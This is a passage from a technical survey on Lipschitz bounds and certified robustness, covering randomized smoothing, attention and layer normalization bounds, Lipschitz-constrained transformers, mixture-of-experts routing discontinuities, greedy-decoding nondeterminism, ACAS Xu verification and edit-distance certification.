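| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 10,000 | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

The last row comes from only 100 test images, so the 74% figure has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 65% to 82%, and the improvement over the 2022 method is uncertain. The lead over networks with a built-in Lipschitz constant is much clearer, since the largest LipNeXt certifies 22.4% at radius 1. However, LipNeXt needs only one pass per image, and its guarantee does not depend on sampling.

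Several newer methods are designed to need less computation. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) combines the denoiser and the classifier in one network. Compared with the 2022 method, this raised certified accuracy on ImageNet by 5.3% on average and cut the computation needed for inference by a factor of 85.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, certify 56.1% of ImageNet images at radius 0.14 with 2,000 samples each. They compare this with 35.0% for a one-pass network from 2023, but LipNeXt has since reached 41.2% at almost the same radius. They also propose a test that uses one sample for certification instead of 1,950. They tune it so that, on average, at most 5% of future inputs pass the test even though an attack has changed their label. This guarantee does not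 hold for each image separately. The test accepts 56% of images, compared with 70% for full sampling.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation that treats the network as linear near the image. The paper reports certifying 81.0% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 3, with distance measured as the sum of the changes, against 29.2% for sampling with the same type of noise. The calculation resembles smooth interpretation and can go wrong in a similar way. The ramp of slope 1,000 from the first section is flat at x = 0.6, so a linear approximation there predicts that noise has no effect, but noise with σ = 0.1 brings the output below one half 16% of the time. Such certificates are sound only if the calculation also bounds the error of its approximation.

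### Smoothing in high dimension

The number of samples needed to estimate a vote share does not depend on the number of pixels. The number of tests in a grid check grows exponentially with the number of input values, whereas 100,000 samples are enough for an ImageNet photograph with 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. High dimension still causes other problems.

The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. With σ = 0.5, almost every noisy copy is about 0.5 × √150,528 ≈ 194 away from the original, while the certified radius is around 1. The base classifier's answers on images within a distance of 10 don't affect the vote, because practically no noisy copy is that close.

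The guarantee is also weak against attacks that change every pixel. Changing all 150,528 values by 1/255 produces a change of length 1.52, which exceeds a certified radius of 1. A better analysis of the same vote shares cannot certify a larger radius, because Cohen and colleagues proved that theirs is the largest possible.

Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more noise. Averaging each 4 × 4 block of a 224-pixel-wide image gives a 56-pixel-wide image with a quarter of the noise, so the larger image can use a σ four times as high, which makes the certified radius four times as large. But changing every pixel by a given amount also produces a change four times as long in the larger image, so the guarantee per pixel is no better.

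### Two uses of the same average

Smooth interpretation and randomized smoothing differ in what they average and in what runs after the calculation.

| | Smooth interpretation | Randomized smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Noise added to | A program's settings | An image |
| Quantity averaged | Error of a simulated run | Votes for each label |
| Approximation | Weighted Gaussians | Random samples |
| Guarantee | None in 2010; an interval around the smoothed value in 2011 | A radius for the smoothed classifier's label, with high probability |
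| What runs in the end | The original program with new settings | The smoothed classifier |

Sampling estimates vote shares more reliably than average errors. A path taken in one of every million noisy runs can change a vote share by at most one millionth. But if the error on that path is a million, it adds 1 to the average error, and a sample of 10,000 runs probably won't include it.

### Running a program in smoothed form

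A program that returns one of a few decisions could be run on many noisy copies of its input, with the most common decision taken as the output. Cohen and colleagues' theorem applies to any such program, whatever branches it contains. Each decision would require many runs, and the program could abstain or give different answers for the same input.

Voting can also change what the program does. Suppose a program opens a valve only if ten readings are all above their limits. If each reading is above its limit by σ, the original program opens the valve, but only 18% of the noisy runs do, so the smoothed program keeps it closed. If all ten readings are above their limits by the same amount, the smoothed program opens the valve only when that amount is at least about 1.5σ. This extra caution may be acceptable, but smoothing can also remove a safety rule. Suppose a program must shut down a machine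 when a reading is between 16.9 and 17.1. With σ = 1, at most 8% of the noisy readings fall in that range, so the smoothed program never shuts the machine down.

When a program's outputs are numerical, averaging can break properties that must hold exactly. A sorting program, for example, must return its input numbers in ascending order. With σ = 0.1, the smoothed version turns (5, 2, 2.1) into about (1.98, 2.12, 5), but 1.98 and 2.12 were not in the input. Taking a vote over the noisy runs instead of averaging them does not help, because nearly every run returns a different array.

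Smoothing can instead help find missing numbers in a program that then runs without noise. In *Bridging Boolean and Quantitative Synthesis Using Smoothed Proof Search*, Chaudhuri, Clochard and Solar-Lezama start from a program with missing numbers, a set of assertions it must satisfy, and a quantity to optimise. Their method smooths the steps of a proof that the assertions hold, then solves a series of increasingly accurate smooth approximations to the original problem. In the limit, the program provably satisfies the assertions with the numbers the method finds. They tested a prototype on two control programs.

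## Transformers, whose attention layers have no global Lipschitz constant

The networks described so far multiply their inputs by weights that stay fixed after training. Transformers, the networks used in today's language models, also contain attention layers, which compute some of their weights from the input. An attention layer multiplies one function of the input by another, as squaring does, and like squaring it is continuous but has no global Lipschitz constant.

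### Dot-product attention

A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token by a vector called its embedding. Attention combines information from different tokens. The layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. Then, for each token i:

- It computes a score for every token j by taking the dot product of i's query and j's key and dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in a query.
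- It applies softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Each weight is proportional to e raised to the score.
- It returns the average of all the values, using these weights.

Attention layers have no global Lipschitz constant because each score is a product of two vectors that both depend on the input. Softmax is not the cause. Luo and colleagues show that its Lipschitz constant is only 1/2, correcting a published figure of 1.

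Suppose an attention layer takes two tokens, the numbers x and R, and all its learned matrices equal 1. The first token's score is x² with itself and xR with the second token. If w is the weight on the second token, the first output is x + w(R − x). At x = 0, both scores are 0, so w is 1/2 and the output is R/2. The output's slope in x at that point is R²/4 + 1/2. The R²/4 term arises because w changes at a rate of R/4 and the output changes R times as much as w.

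| R | Output at x = 0 | Output at x = 0.01 | Slope at x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.507 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 5 | 5.25 | 25.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 73.1 | 2,500.5 |

For R = 100, moving x from −0.05 to 0.05 raises the output from 0.6 to 99.3. The layer is then close to the program "if x > 0 then return 100, else return x".

*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant, whether distance is measured by Euclidean length, the sum of the changes or the largest change. The proof sets one token to zero, so that all its scores are 0 and its output is the average of the n tokens. In one dimension, with all weight matrices equal to 1, the slope of this output with respect to that token is the variance of the tokens plus 1/n. The slope is unbounded because the variance can be arbitrarily large. Attention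 still has no global Lipschitz constant when constants are added to the queries and keys.

### Bounds for tokens of limited size

If every token's vector has length at most R, attention does have a Lipschitz constant. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, prove that for n tokens and Euclidean distance it is at most

√3 × ‖V‖ × √(‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n)

where V is the value matrix and A combines the query and key matrices with the division by √d. In the two-token example with R = 10, this gives 520, about 20 times the slope of 25.5.

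For long texts, the bound grows in proportion to √n, and this growth does occur in the worst case. If one token receives nearly all the attention weight from every other token, moving its value by a distance of 1 moves each of the n outputs by about 1, so the combined output moves a Euclidean distance of about √n. Castin and colleagues also give a bound that does not depend on n, but it contains the factor e^(2‖A‖R²), which is about 10⁸⁷ for ‖A‖ = 1 and R = 10.

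On ordinary text, the constant can grow more slowly than √n. Castin and colleagues measured slopes in the language models BERT and GPT-2 on passages of 2 to 100 tokens. In BERT and an untrained GPT-2, the slope grew roughly like n^(1/4), so a passage 16 times as long had about twice the slope. Inputs designed to be difficult produced √n growth. In the trained GPT-2, growth on ordinary text could be faster than √n, apparently because longer passages also had larger token vectors. The passages were short by current standards, so these rates may not hold for long documents.

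*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) treats the restriction to bounded inputs as insignificant, because a transformer has only finitely many possible inputs. This guarantees that some Lipschitz constant exists, but it may be large. Kim and colleagues add that the inputs to each later layer lie in a region that depends on the weights of the earlier layers, so bounding the whole network's constant requires tracking how these regions grow.

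### Layer normalization

Transformers usually control the size of attention's inputs with layer normalization. For each token, it subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. (It then applies a learned scale and shift, which the examples here leave out.)

For an input with only two entries, a and b, layer normalization is a branch that returns (1, −1) if a > b and (−1, 1) if a < b. At a = b the standard deviation is 0 and the result is undefined. With more entries, the slope is inversely proportional to the standard deviation and grows without limit as the entries become equal. *LipsFormer* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) concludes that layer normalization is not Lipschitz.

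Programmers usually add a small constant ε to the variance before taking the square root, to prevent division by zero. This replaces the jump with a steep but continuous slope. For ε = 10⁻⁵, the Euclidean Lipschitz constant is 1/√ε, or about 316. When change is measured by the largest change in any entry, Kim and colleagues prove a bound that comes to about 243,000 for vectors of 768 entries, though they describe it as loose.

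Normalization also bounds the length of the vectors that reach the attention layer. A normalized vector with 768 entries has length at most √768, or about 27.7, however large the original was. An attention layer that receives only normalized vectors therefore has a finite Lipschitz constant. The theorem of Kim and colleagues still holds, because it concerns attention without normalization.

A whole transformer that normalizes in this way before each attention layer has a global Lipschitz constant, but the provable bound is too large to be useful. With 1,000 tokens and ‖A‖ = ‖V‖ = 1, Castin and colleagues' bound is about 84,000. Multiplying it by 316 to account for the normalization gives 27 million for one layer, and multiplying the bounds of 12 such layers gives about 10⁸⁹.

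### Lipschitz versions of attention

Kim and colleagues replace the dot product with a negative squared distance, so that tokens with similar vectors get the highest scores. In the two-token example, the scores become 0 and −(x − R)². If R is large and x is near 0, the second token gets almost no weight. The slope of the first output with respect to x depends only on the distance between the tokens and never exceeds about 1.3, whatever R is.

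For vectors, the layer has a Lipschitz constant only if the query and key matrices are the same. The bound on that constant then grows roughly like log n when distance is measured by the largest change in any entry, and like √n × log n when distance is Euclidean.

Kim and colleagues tested how much this hurts performance by training models, at a fixed learning rate, to predict the next character of English text. For the last row of the table, they also divided each attention layer's output by the layer's bound, which limits its Lipschitz constant to 1. Lower losses are better.

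| Attention | 2 layers | 8 layers | 10 layers | 18 layers | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 1.061 | 1.017 | 1.025 | Training failed | 1.017 |
| Squared distance | 1.168 | 1.024 | 1.019 | 1.034 | 1.008 |
| Squared distance, constant at most 1 | 1.246 | 1.079 | 1.072 | 1.031 | 1.029 |

The constrained layers do worse in shallow networks, but adding layers can make up most of the difference. Dot-product attention did not train beyond 10 layers at a fixed learning rate.

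LipsFormer, an image classifier, instead uses cosine similarity, which depends on the directions of the query and key but not on their lengths. It divides each vector q by √(|q|² + ε), so large inputs cannot produce large scores. But this makes the layer steep near zero. In one dimension, the normalized value rises from near −1 to near 1 around q = 0, where its slope is 1,000 if ε = 10⁻⁶. The proved Euclidean bound for the layer grows with the square of the number of tokens and with 1/√ε. It is about 400 million for 128 tokens, ε = 10⁻⁶, weight norms of 1 and scores between −12 and 12.

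Qi and colleagues also replace layer normalization with a step that subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. For vectors with 768 entries, this step has Lipschitz constant 768/767, but it does not limit the size of its output. They aim for stable training rather than certification, and they control the constants only at the start of training. One version reached 82.7% accuracy on ImageNet without warm-up, the usual initial period of low learning rates.

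A third change, which Large and colleagues proposed in 2024, keeps the dot product but divides it by d instead of √d. Suppose queries and keys have a root-mean-square (RMS) size of at most 1, meaning that the average of their squared entries is at most 1. Their dot product then lies between −d and d, so the scores lie between −1 and 1. This makes the constant small but prevents the layer from concentrating on one token. Among 1,000 tokens, even a perfect match gets at most 0.7% of the weight. Larger queries and keys allow sharper attention but raise the constant.

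### Training with an enforced bound

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, used this rescaled attention and limited the weights throughout training. They removed layer normalization and divided the GELU activation function by its steepest slope.

They also changed the skip connections. An ordinary one can double the constant even if the block of layers it skips has constant 1. Over their network's 24 skip connections, this would allow a factor of 2²⁴, or about 17 million. They instead compute

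(23/24) × x + (1/24) × block(x)

which has constant at most 1 if the block does.

After every training step, the program brings the weight matrices back within a chosen norm limit. Spectral normalization does this by dividing the whole matrix by its norm. Another method, the soft cap, replaces each stretching factor s of the matrix with s − αs³ and then applies s + αs³ to the result. With α = 0.1, a factor of 1 shrinks to 0.973, while a factor of 0.1 hardly changes. The program can apply the soft cap using only matrix multiplications, without computing the individual factors.

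The soft cap works with the optimizer Muon, whose updates have a known maximum norm, so the program can set α just large enough to cancel the most growth an update can cause. The more common optimizer AdamW gives no such limit. In 2,400 training runs on small networks, Muon produced both lower losses and lower Lipschitz bounds than AdamW.

Newhouse and colleagues compute a bound for the whole transformer by first limiting the size of the vectors at every layer and then combining the layers' constants. They measure distance by the largest RMS change in any token's vector, so the bound does not grow with the length of the text. Their printed formula divides by GELU's steepest slope twice, which makes the bounds slightly too small. For the model with a bound of 10, the error is less than 10%.

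A model with 2 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 2 predicted the next character in Shakespeare's plays with 60% accuracy. Its loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a public baseline that may not have been well tuned.

A harder test used models with 145 million parameters and text from the internet. The baseline is a heavily optimised version of GPT-2.

| Model | Weight norm limit | Proved bound | Next-token accuracy | Largest activation |
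|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalization | 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| LipsFormer design | None | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1% | 61 |
| Soft cap | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| Spectral normalization, four times the training text | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |
| Baseline | None | None | 39.4% | 148,480 |

With a bound of 10, the model has little more than half the baseline's accuracy. Its loss is 5.05 compared with 3.28, so it typically gives the correct token about one sixth of the probability that the baseline does. Matching the baseline required a bound of 10²⁶⁴ and four times as much training text. The figure for LipsFormer is probably too low, because the calculation used 128, the number of entries in a query, but the theorem of Qi and colleagues requires the number of tokens.

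The bound of 10²⁶⁴ is so large because the layers' limits multiply. With a weight norm limit of 16, a block with two weight matrices can have a constant of up to 256. The attention bound also grows with the square of the vectors' possible size, which can increase from layer to layer. Newhouse and colleagues plausibly interpret the small activations as a sign that the model operates far from this worst case. But a network with small activations can still be steep, and they did not report measurements of the model's slopes. The experiment therefore shows the tradeoff required for a small provable bound with this method, but doesn't establish what tradeoff a small true constant would require.

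### Certified radii and other uses

A classifier with a margin of 10 and a bound of 10²⁶⁴ would have a certified radius of about 10⁻²⁶³. Brau and colleagues wrote in 2026 that no transformer has certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional models. LipsFormer is far more accurate on ImageNet than the largest LipNeXt, but LipNeXt certifies 41.2% of the images at a radius of 36/255. Randomized smoothing works for transformers too, but needs many runs per image.

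A local bound can be small even when the global one is huge or infinite. In the two-token example with R = 10, let x vary between 4 and 6. The second token's score is then at least 24 higher than the first's, so the second token gets almost all the weight. The slope of the first output with respect to x stays below one billionth over this range, compared with 25.5 at x = 0. Such a bound supports a proof about one input and those near it, provided the analysis also tracks how far the vectors can move in every earlier layer.

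For now, Lipschitz designs are more useful for making training stable. In the internet-text experiment, the modified transformer, which had no layer normalization, diverged without weight limits and trained normally with them. The baseline also trained well with ordinary stabilizing methods, so stable training does not require a small Lipschitz bound. Brau and colleagues regard it as an open question how much the Lipschitz property itself matters for training.

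For language models, these bounds apply to changes in embeddings, but users change whole tokens. In the model with a bound of 10, embeddings have an RMS size of at most 1, so replacing one token can move the input by up to 2 and the vector of next-token scores by up to 20. Even a small change in the scores can change which token is chosen next.

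## Expert routing, token choice and other hard decisions inside neural systems

Many language models make hard choices before they pick the next token. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain several sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. This lets the model have many more weights without using much more computation per token. But the router's choice is a branch, so such a layer is usually discontinuous even if every expert is Lipschitz.

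### Top-k routing

The router gives each expert a score, usually an affine function of the token's vector, and keeps the k experts with the highest scores. The layer returns a weighted average of their outputs. In the formula that Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) use in *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, a chosen expert with score zᵢ has weight

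e^(zᵢ) / (sum of e^(zⱼ) over the k chosen experts)

and all other experts have weight 0.

Suppose a layer has two experts and k = 1. For one input, the first expert has score 1.0000 and returns 2, while the second has score 0.9995 and returns 10, so the layer returns 2. If the second score rises by 0.001, to 1.0005, the layer returns 10. Near a tie, an arbitrarily small change in the input can cause this jump of 8.

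With a larger k, the jump is the difference between the two experts' outputs times the weight that moves from one to the other. If we add a third expert with score 1.5 and output 1 and set k = 2, the third expert gets 62% of the weight, and whichever of the other two has the higher score gets the remaining 38%. The same change of 0.001 then moves the output from 1.38 to 4.40.

The layer's output does not jump at a tie if the competing experts return the same output there, as Chaudhuri and colleagues require of the two branches of a conditional. It also does not jump if an expert's weight has already fallen to zero when the router drops it.

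### Attacks on mixtures of experts

In practice, experts seem to give fairly similar outputs when the router scores them almost equally. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts*, Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues (2022) attacked an image transformer that picks 2 of 32 experts in every other feed-forward layer. By their measure, the strongest attack changed up to about half of the expert choices in one layer. Yet over a wide range of attack sizes, the model made fewer errors than an ordinary transformer with the same basic architecture.

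The paper describes the two models as needing the same amount of computation, but the mixture needed 12.4 billion operations per image and the ordinary model 8.9 billion. A larger ordinary model that roughly matched the mixture's accuracy needed 17.9 billion. The mixture also had a lower error on unattacked ImageNet photographs, 17.8% compared with 19.3% for the ordinary model. The experiment therefore shows that hard routing did not make this model unusually fragile, but it doesn't establish a bound on the jumps.

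Puigcerver and colleagues' theory concerns a continuous version in which every expert runs and softmax sets the weights. When two experts have equal weight, the router contributes at most

¼ × |f₁ − f₂| × |s₁ − s₂|

to the slope, where f₁ and f₂ are the experts' outputs and s₁ and s₂ are the weight vectors that produce their scores. In the two-expert example, the outputs differ by 8, so a change of 0.001 in one score moves the output by only 0.002. The price is running every expert, which defeats the purpose of routing.

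### Continuous routers

Several designs make routing continuous with less computation. Soft MoE, for example, gives each expert weighted mixtures of all the tokens instead of assigning tokens to experts. Tran Huu and colleagues point out that this breaks the causal order required for text generation, because the result for one token depends on later ones.

*ReMoE* (2024) uses the ReLU of each expert's score as its weight. An expert switches off when its score reaches 0, where its weight is also 0, so the output does not jump. The number of active experts is no longer fixed, so training needs a penalty to reduce it. According to Tran Huu and colleagues, the router needs training from scratch, and the first phase takes nearly as much compute as training a model in which every expert is active.

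Their own method keeps top-k routing but adds experts whose scores are within ε of the k-th highest. It multiplies each added expert's weight by a factor that rises continuously from 0, when the expert's score is ε below the k-th highest, to 1 at a tie. With ε = 0.1 in the two-expert example, the output rises from 2 to 10 as the second score goes from 0.1 below the first to 0.1 above it, passing through 6 at the tie. The average slope is 40, so a change of 0.001 in the score moves the output by about 0.04. A smaller ε adds fewer experts but makes the output change more steeply.

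Training adjusts ε so that the layer uses half an extra expert on average. This is feasible because ties are rare and mostly involve only two experts. In a large ball of radius R, the share of inputs within distance ε of a tie is roughly proportional to ε/R for two-way ties and to (ε/R)² for three-way ties.

Tran Huu and colleagues model random noise as a random walk in continuous time. They prove that the walk eventually crosses a boundary, where choices tie, and that with probability 1 the crossing is at a two-way tie. If the distance to the nearest boundary equals one standard deviation of the accumulated noise, the probability that the walk has already reached a boundary is at least 32%.

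The smoothing was tested on a language model with 16 experts and k = 2. The table gives the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, on ordinary text and on text altered by an attack.

| Routing | Ordinary text | Attacked text | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-2 | 35.52 | 44.18 | 24% |
| ReLU | 35.35 | 44.00 | 24% |
| Smoothed, 2.5 experts on average | 34.35 | 42.85 | 25% |
| Smoothed in training, top-2 afterwards | 34.62 | 43.18 | 25% |

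Smoothing lowers both errors, but the attack does about the same relative damage to all four models, so the results are not evidence that continuous routing protects against this attack. About three quarters of the improvement remains after the smoothing is removed, which means most of it comes from easier training rather than a continuous function at run time.

### Greedy decoding

A language model produces text by scoring every possible next token, choosing one, and adding it to the text it reads at the next step. At temperature zero it always chooses the highest-scoring token. This is called greedy decoding. If two tokens score 7.500 and 7.499, an error of 0.002 can change the choice, and every later score then depends on a different text. Text generation has no mechanism for bringing the two versions back together, whereas runs of Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm that break a tie differently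 soon return to nearly the same state.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported how often a model's outputs differ for the same input. The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a mixture-of-experts model, at temperature zero, and got 80 different texts of 1,000 tokens each. All were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 runs continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The most common text occurred only 78 times, so the 992 runs must have split again later.

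The cause was rounding combined with changes in the batch size, the number of requests the server handled together. A rounded sum depends on the order of the additions, and the server's routines change that order when the batch size changes. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server. The lab points out that the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives identical bits every time, which counts against the common explanation that processor cores finishing in an unpredictable order are the cause.

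The lab rewrote the routines so that the order no longer depends on the batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short texts took 42 seconds with the new routines, compared with 26 before. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how another serving system adopted them. The new routines remove one source of small errors but leave the jump in place, so a different processor can still produce a different text.

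Changing the number format has a similar effect. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran six models in two 16-bit formats on the same hardware, and between 49% and 100% of prompts gave different texts. For one small model, 59 of 100 mathematics problems gave different texts. Where the texts diverged, the median gap between the top two token scores was about 0.00001, and in 30 cases the scores were exactly equal. At comparable steps in the runs that agreed, the median gap was 5.9.

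Different texts can still have the same practical result. For a model with 3 billion parameters, only 26% of generated programs were identical in both formats, but 98% either passed their tests in both or failed in both. In 19% of cases on mathematics problems, however, the same model's final answer was correct in one format and wrong in the other. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) finds that the two most likely tokens often have nearly equal probabilities in reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering.

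The chance of at least one flip grows with the length of the text. If each token independently has a 0.1% chance of flipping, a 1,000-token text has a 63% chance of containing at least one flip.

Du and colleagues reduced the problem by recomputing the final layer in 32-bit arithmetic whenever the gap was below 0.001, which happened at about 1% of steps. On one type of processor, this raised the share of identical texts by 22 to 36 percentage points and increased running time by at most 4%. A few models did not benefit, and the benefit disappeared for batches of eight or more, where errors from earlier layers dominated.

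### ACAS Xu

The ACAS Xu system advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its original design looked up each advisory in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. *Reluplex* (2017) describes 45 small neural networks that replace an early prototype of this table and together need less than 3 megabytes. Researchers still use these networks to compare verifiers, as in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026).

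The system receives seven inputs. Five are measurements: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. The other two are the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft are at the same altitude, which the designers reduced to nine values. Each of the 5 × 9 = 45 combinations has its own network, which computes a score for each of the five advisories: no turn, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

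| Part of the system | Behaviour | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of one network | Continuous in the five measurements | Interval or Lipschitz bounds |
| Choice of network | Jumps with the previous advisory or the time value | A separate proof for each network |
| Choice of advisory | Jumps when the lowest two scores tie | A bound on the gap, or a case for each advisory |
| Angle to the other aircraft | Jumps from π to −π directly behind | A case for each side |
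| Repeated use | Each advisory changes the flight path and the next network | Cases for sequences of advisories |

One of the standard ACAS Xu properties requires that the system not advise "no turn" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. For a single network, this means that "no turn" never has the lowest score on a certain box of measurements. Reluplex proved this for 42 networks, one at a time, in a total of just under eight hours. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) shows that newer verifiers answer many ACAS Xu queries in seconds.

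These proofs do not show that the aircraft avoid each other. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, note that the standard format for such queries can refer to only one network at a time, so it cannot express a property that involves several networks.

Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the whole loop in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder that flies straight. Their method rounds the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings before running a network, which turns the controller into a finite table. It then starts from every possible near-collision and works backwards one second at a time, checking which rounded states and previous advisories could have led there. The method works for any kind of network, continuous or not.

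The search divided the near-collisions into about 1.27 million cases and usually found a failure within a minute. Bak and Tran replayed the failures without rounding and confirmed that the original system also had near-collisions. In one, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back. In another, the advice switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near-collision, just as the angle to the intruder jumped from −π to π. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause. The intruder had barely moved relative to the aircraft, so the discontinuity came from how the system represents angles. Giving the networks the sine and cosine of the angle would remove it.

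When the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, they proved the rounded system safe in about 32 minutes, using 3.7 million cases. The proof does not cover the unrounded system. Random testing would have been a poor substitute for the search because near-collisions were rare in simulation. In 1.5 million simulated encounters at the same altitude, an average of 17 ended in a near-collision, and the average was 0.07 when the altitudes initially differed.

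A newer design stores corrections for the network's mistakes in a small table. The system checks this table first and uses the network only if the input is not there. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) compared a network with the original table at every grid point of two simplified collision-avoidance systems. In the best designs, the network was right for at least 97% of the points. With the corrections, the system reproduces the original table exactly at every grid point, but this guarantee covers measurements between the points only if the system rounds them to the grid. An earlier version of the method used a verifier to check whole boxes of inputs, so its guarantee also covered the space between grid points.

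### Steps, rounding and external tools

A network's activation functions can also be discontinuous. A step activation returns 1 when its input is positive and 0 otherwise, so each unit is a threshold program and the layer has no Lipschitz constant.

Quantized activations round each value to a multiple of some step size q, which saves memory and time. Rounding moves a value by at most q/2. If a value has Lipschitz constant K before rounding, an input change of size d therefore changes the rounded value by at most

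Kd + q

For K = 2, d = 0.001 and q = 0.01, the bound Kd + q is 0.012. The q term remains however small d is, and later layers can amplify it, but a fine enough quantization still allows useful bounds. Szász and colleagues mention a related advantage of fixed-point numbers: they have constant spacing and a known limit on rounding error, so a proof can cover the network as it actually runs.

Calls to external tools are harder to bound. If a language model writes a database query, changing one token can retrieve a different record, which then becomes part of the model's input. Even a tight bound on the model's scores does not limit how much two records can differ, so proving a bound requires analysing the tool as an ordinary program.

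### Certifying text under edit distance

A classifier that only reads text can have a Lipschitz bound despite hard choices between tokens, provided the distance suits text. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. Different texts are at least 1 apart, as different integers are, so every score is continuous under this distance and only the size of its Lipschitz constant matters.

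Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, compute a Lipschitz constant for convolutional classifiers. The classifier turns each character into a vector, passes the sequence through convolutional layers, sums the output vectors and computes the scores from the sum. Inserting a character changes the length of the sequence, so the usual distances between vectors do not apply inside the network. They use the ERP distance, which is the smallest total size of the edits that turn one sequence of vectors into another. The size of an insertion or deletion is the norm of the vector, and the size of a replacement is the distance between the old vector and the new one.

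For two classes a and b, the difference between their scores has a constant of at most

G = ‖w_a − w_b‖ × M₁ × … × M_l × M_E

Here M_E is the most that one edit can change the input after its characters become vectors. It equals the greatest length of any character's vector or the greatest distance between two of them, whichever is larger. A convolution uses each vector at several positions, so Mᵢ is the sum of the norms of layer i's weight matrices for all these positions. The vectors w_a and w_b are the final weights of the two classes.

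Dividing the margin by G and rounding down gives a number of edits that cannot make class b overtake class a. The smallest such number over all rival classes is the certified radius. With a margin of 2.7 and G = 1 for every rival, no two edits can change the label. With a margin of 0.9, the certified radius is 0, because the smallest edit has distance 1.

This needs only one run of the classifier. Checking every edited text separately would take far longer, because a text of 100 characters from an alphabet of 60 has about 12,000 variants at distance 1 and roughly 70 million at distance 2. Intervals do not handle insertions well either, because they assume an input of fixed length.

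After training with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the method certified 38.80% of test articles in AG-News, a collection of news stories sorted by topic, as correctly classified at distance 1, and 13.93% at distance 2. The method has so far been limited to convolutional classifiers. The guarantee makes sense only if a few edits should not change the answer, which is reasonable for the topic of a news story but not for medical notes, where a single letter can reverse the meaning.

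### Options for a verifier

A verifier can split the problem at a hard choice and prove each case separately. Within each case, the scores are continuous again. This works for the 45 networks of ACAS Xu but quickly becomes impractical in a mixture-of-experts model. Choosing 2 of 16 experts allows 120 pairs, so 12 such layers allow about 9 × 10²⁴ combinations for a single token. Splitting may still be practical on a small region of inputs, where most combinations cannot occur, as with ReLUs.

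Alternatively, the verifier can prove that the margin between the selected and rejected options is never small. If each routing score has Lipschitz constant K and the input moves by d, the same experts remain active as long as the gap between the k-th highest score and the next is larger than 2Kd, so the layer behaves like an ordinary continuous one. Such a proof cannot cover a whole connected input space unless the choice is the same everywhere, because a discrete choice that varies across the space must jump somewhere, as a classifier's labels do.

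A weaker version requires only that small margins be rare. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) assumes that, for any flat boundary, the probability that an input lies within a distance t of it is at most Ct. If C is 2, at most 0.2% of inputs lie within 0.001 of a given boundary. Under this assumption, a small change to the router's weights changes routing only slightly on average over inputs. Some such restriction is necessary, since *Sparsity Saves Compute, Not Samples* (2026) shows that Lipschitz dependence on the weights alone does not guarantee that top-k routing can be learned from data. A bound on the average effect gives little protection against an attacker, who can search for inputs near a tie.

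The remaining option is to replace the choice with a continuous operation, such as ReLU routing or an average over noisy inputs. This works for experts, because a network can blend their outputs, but it doesn't work for every decision. When two aircraft meet head-on, a strong left turn and a strong right turn may both be safe, but their average is to fly straight ahead. A controller whose turn rate changes continuously from one to the other has to fly straight ahead for some inputs in between.
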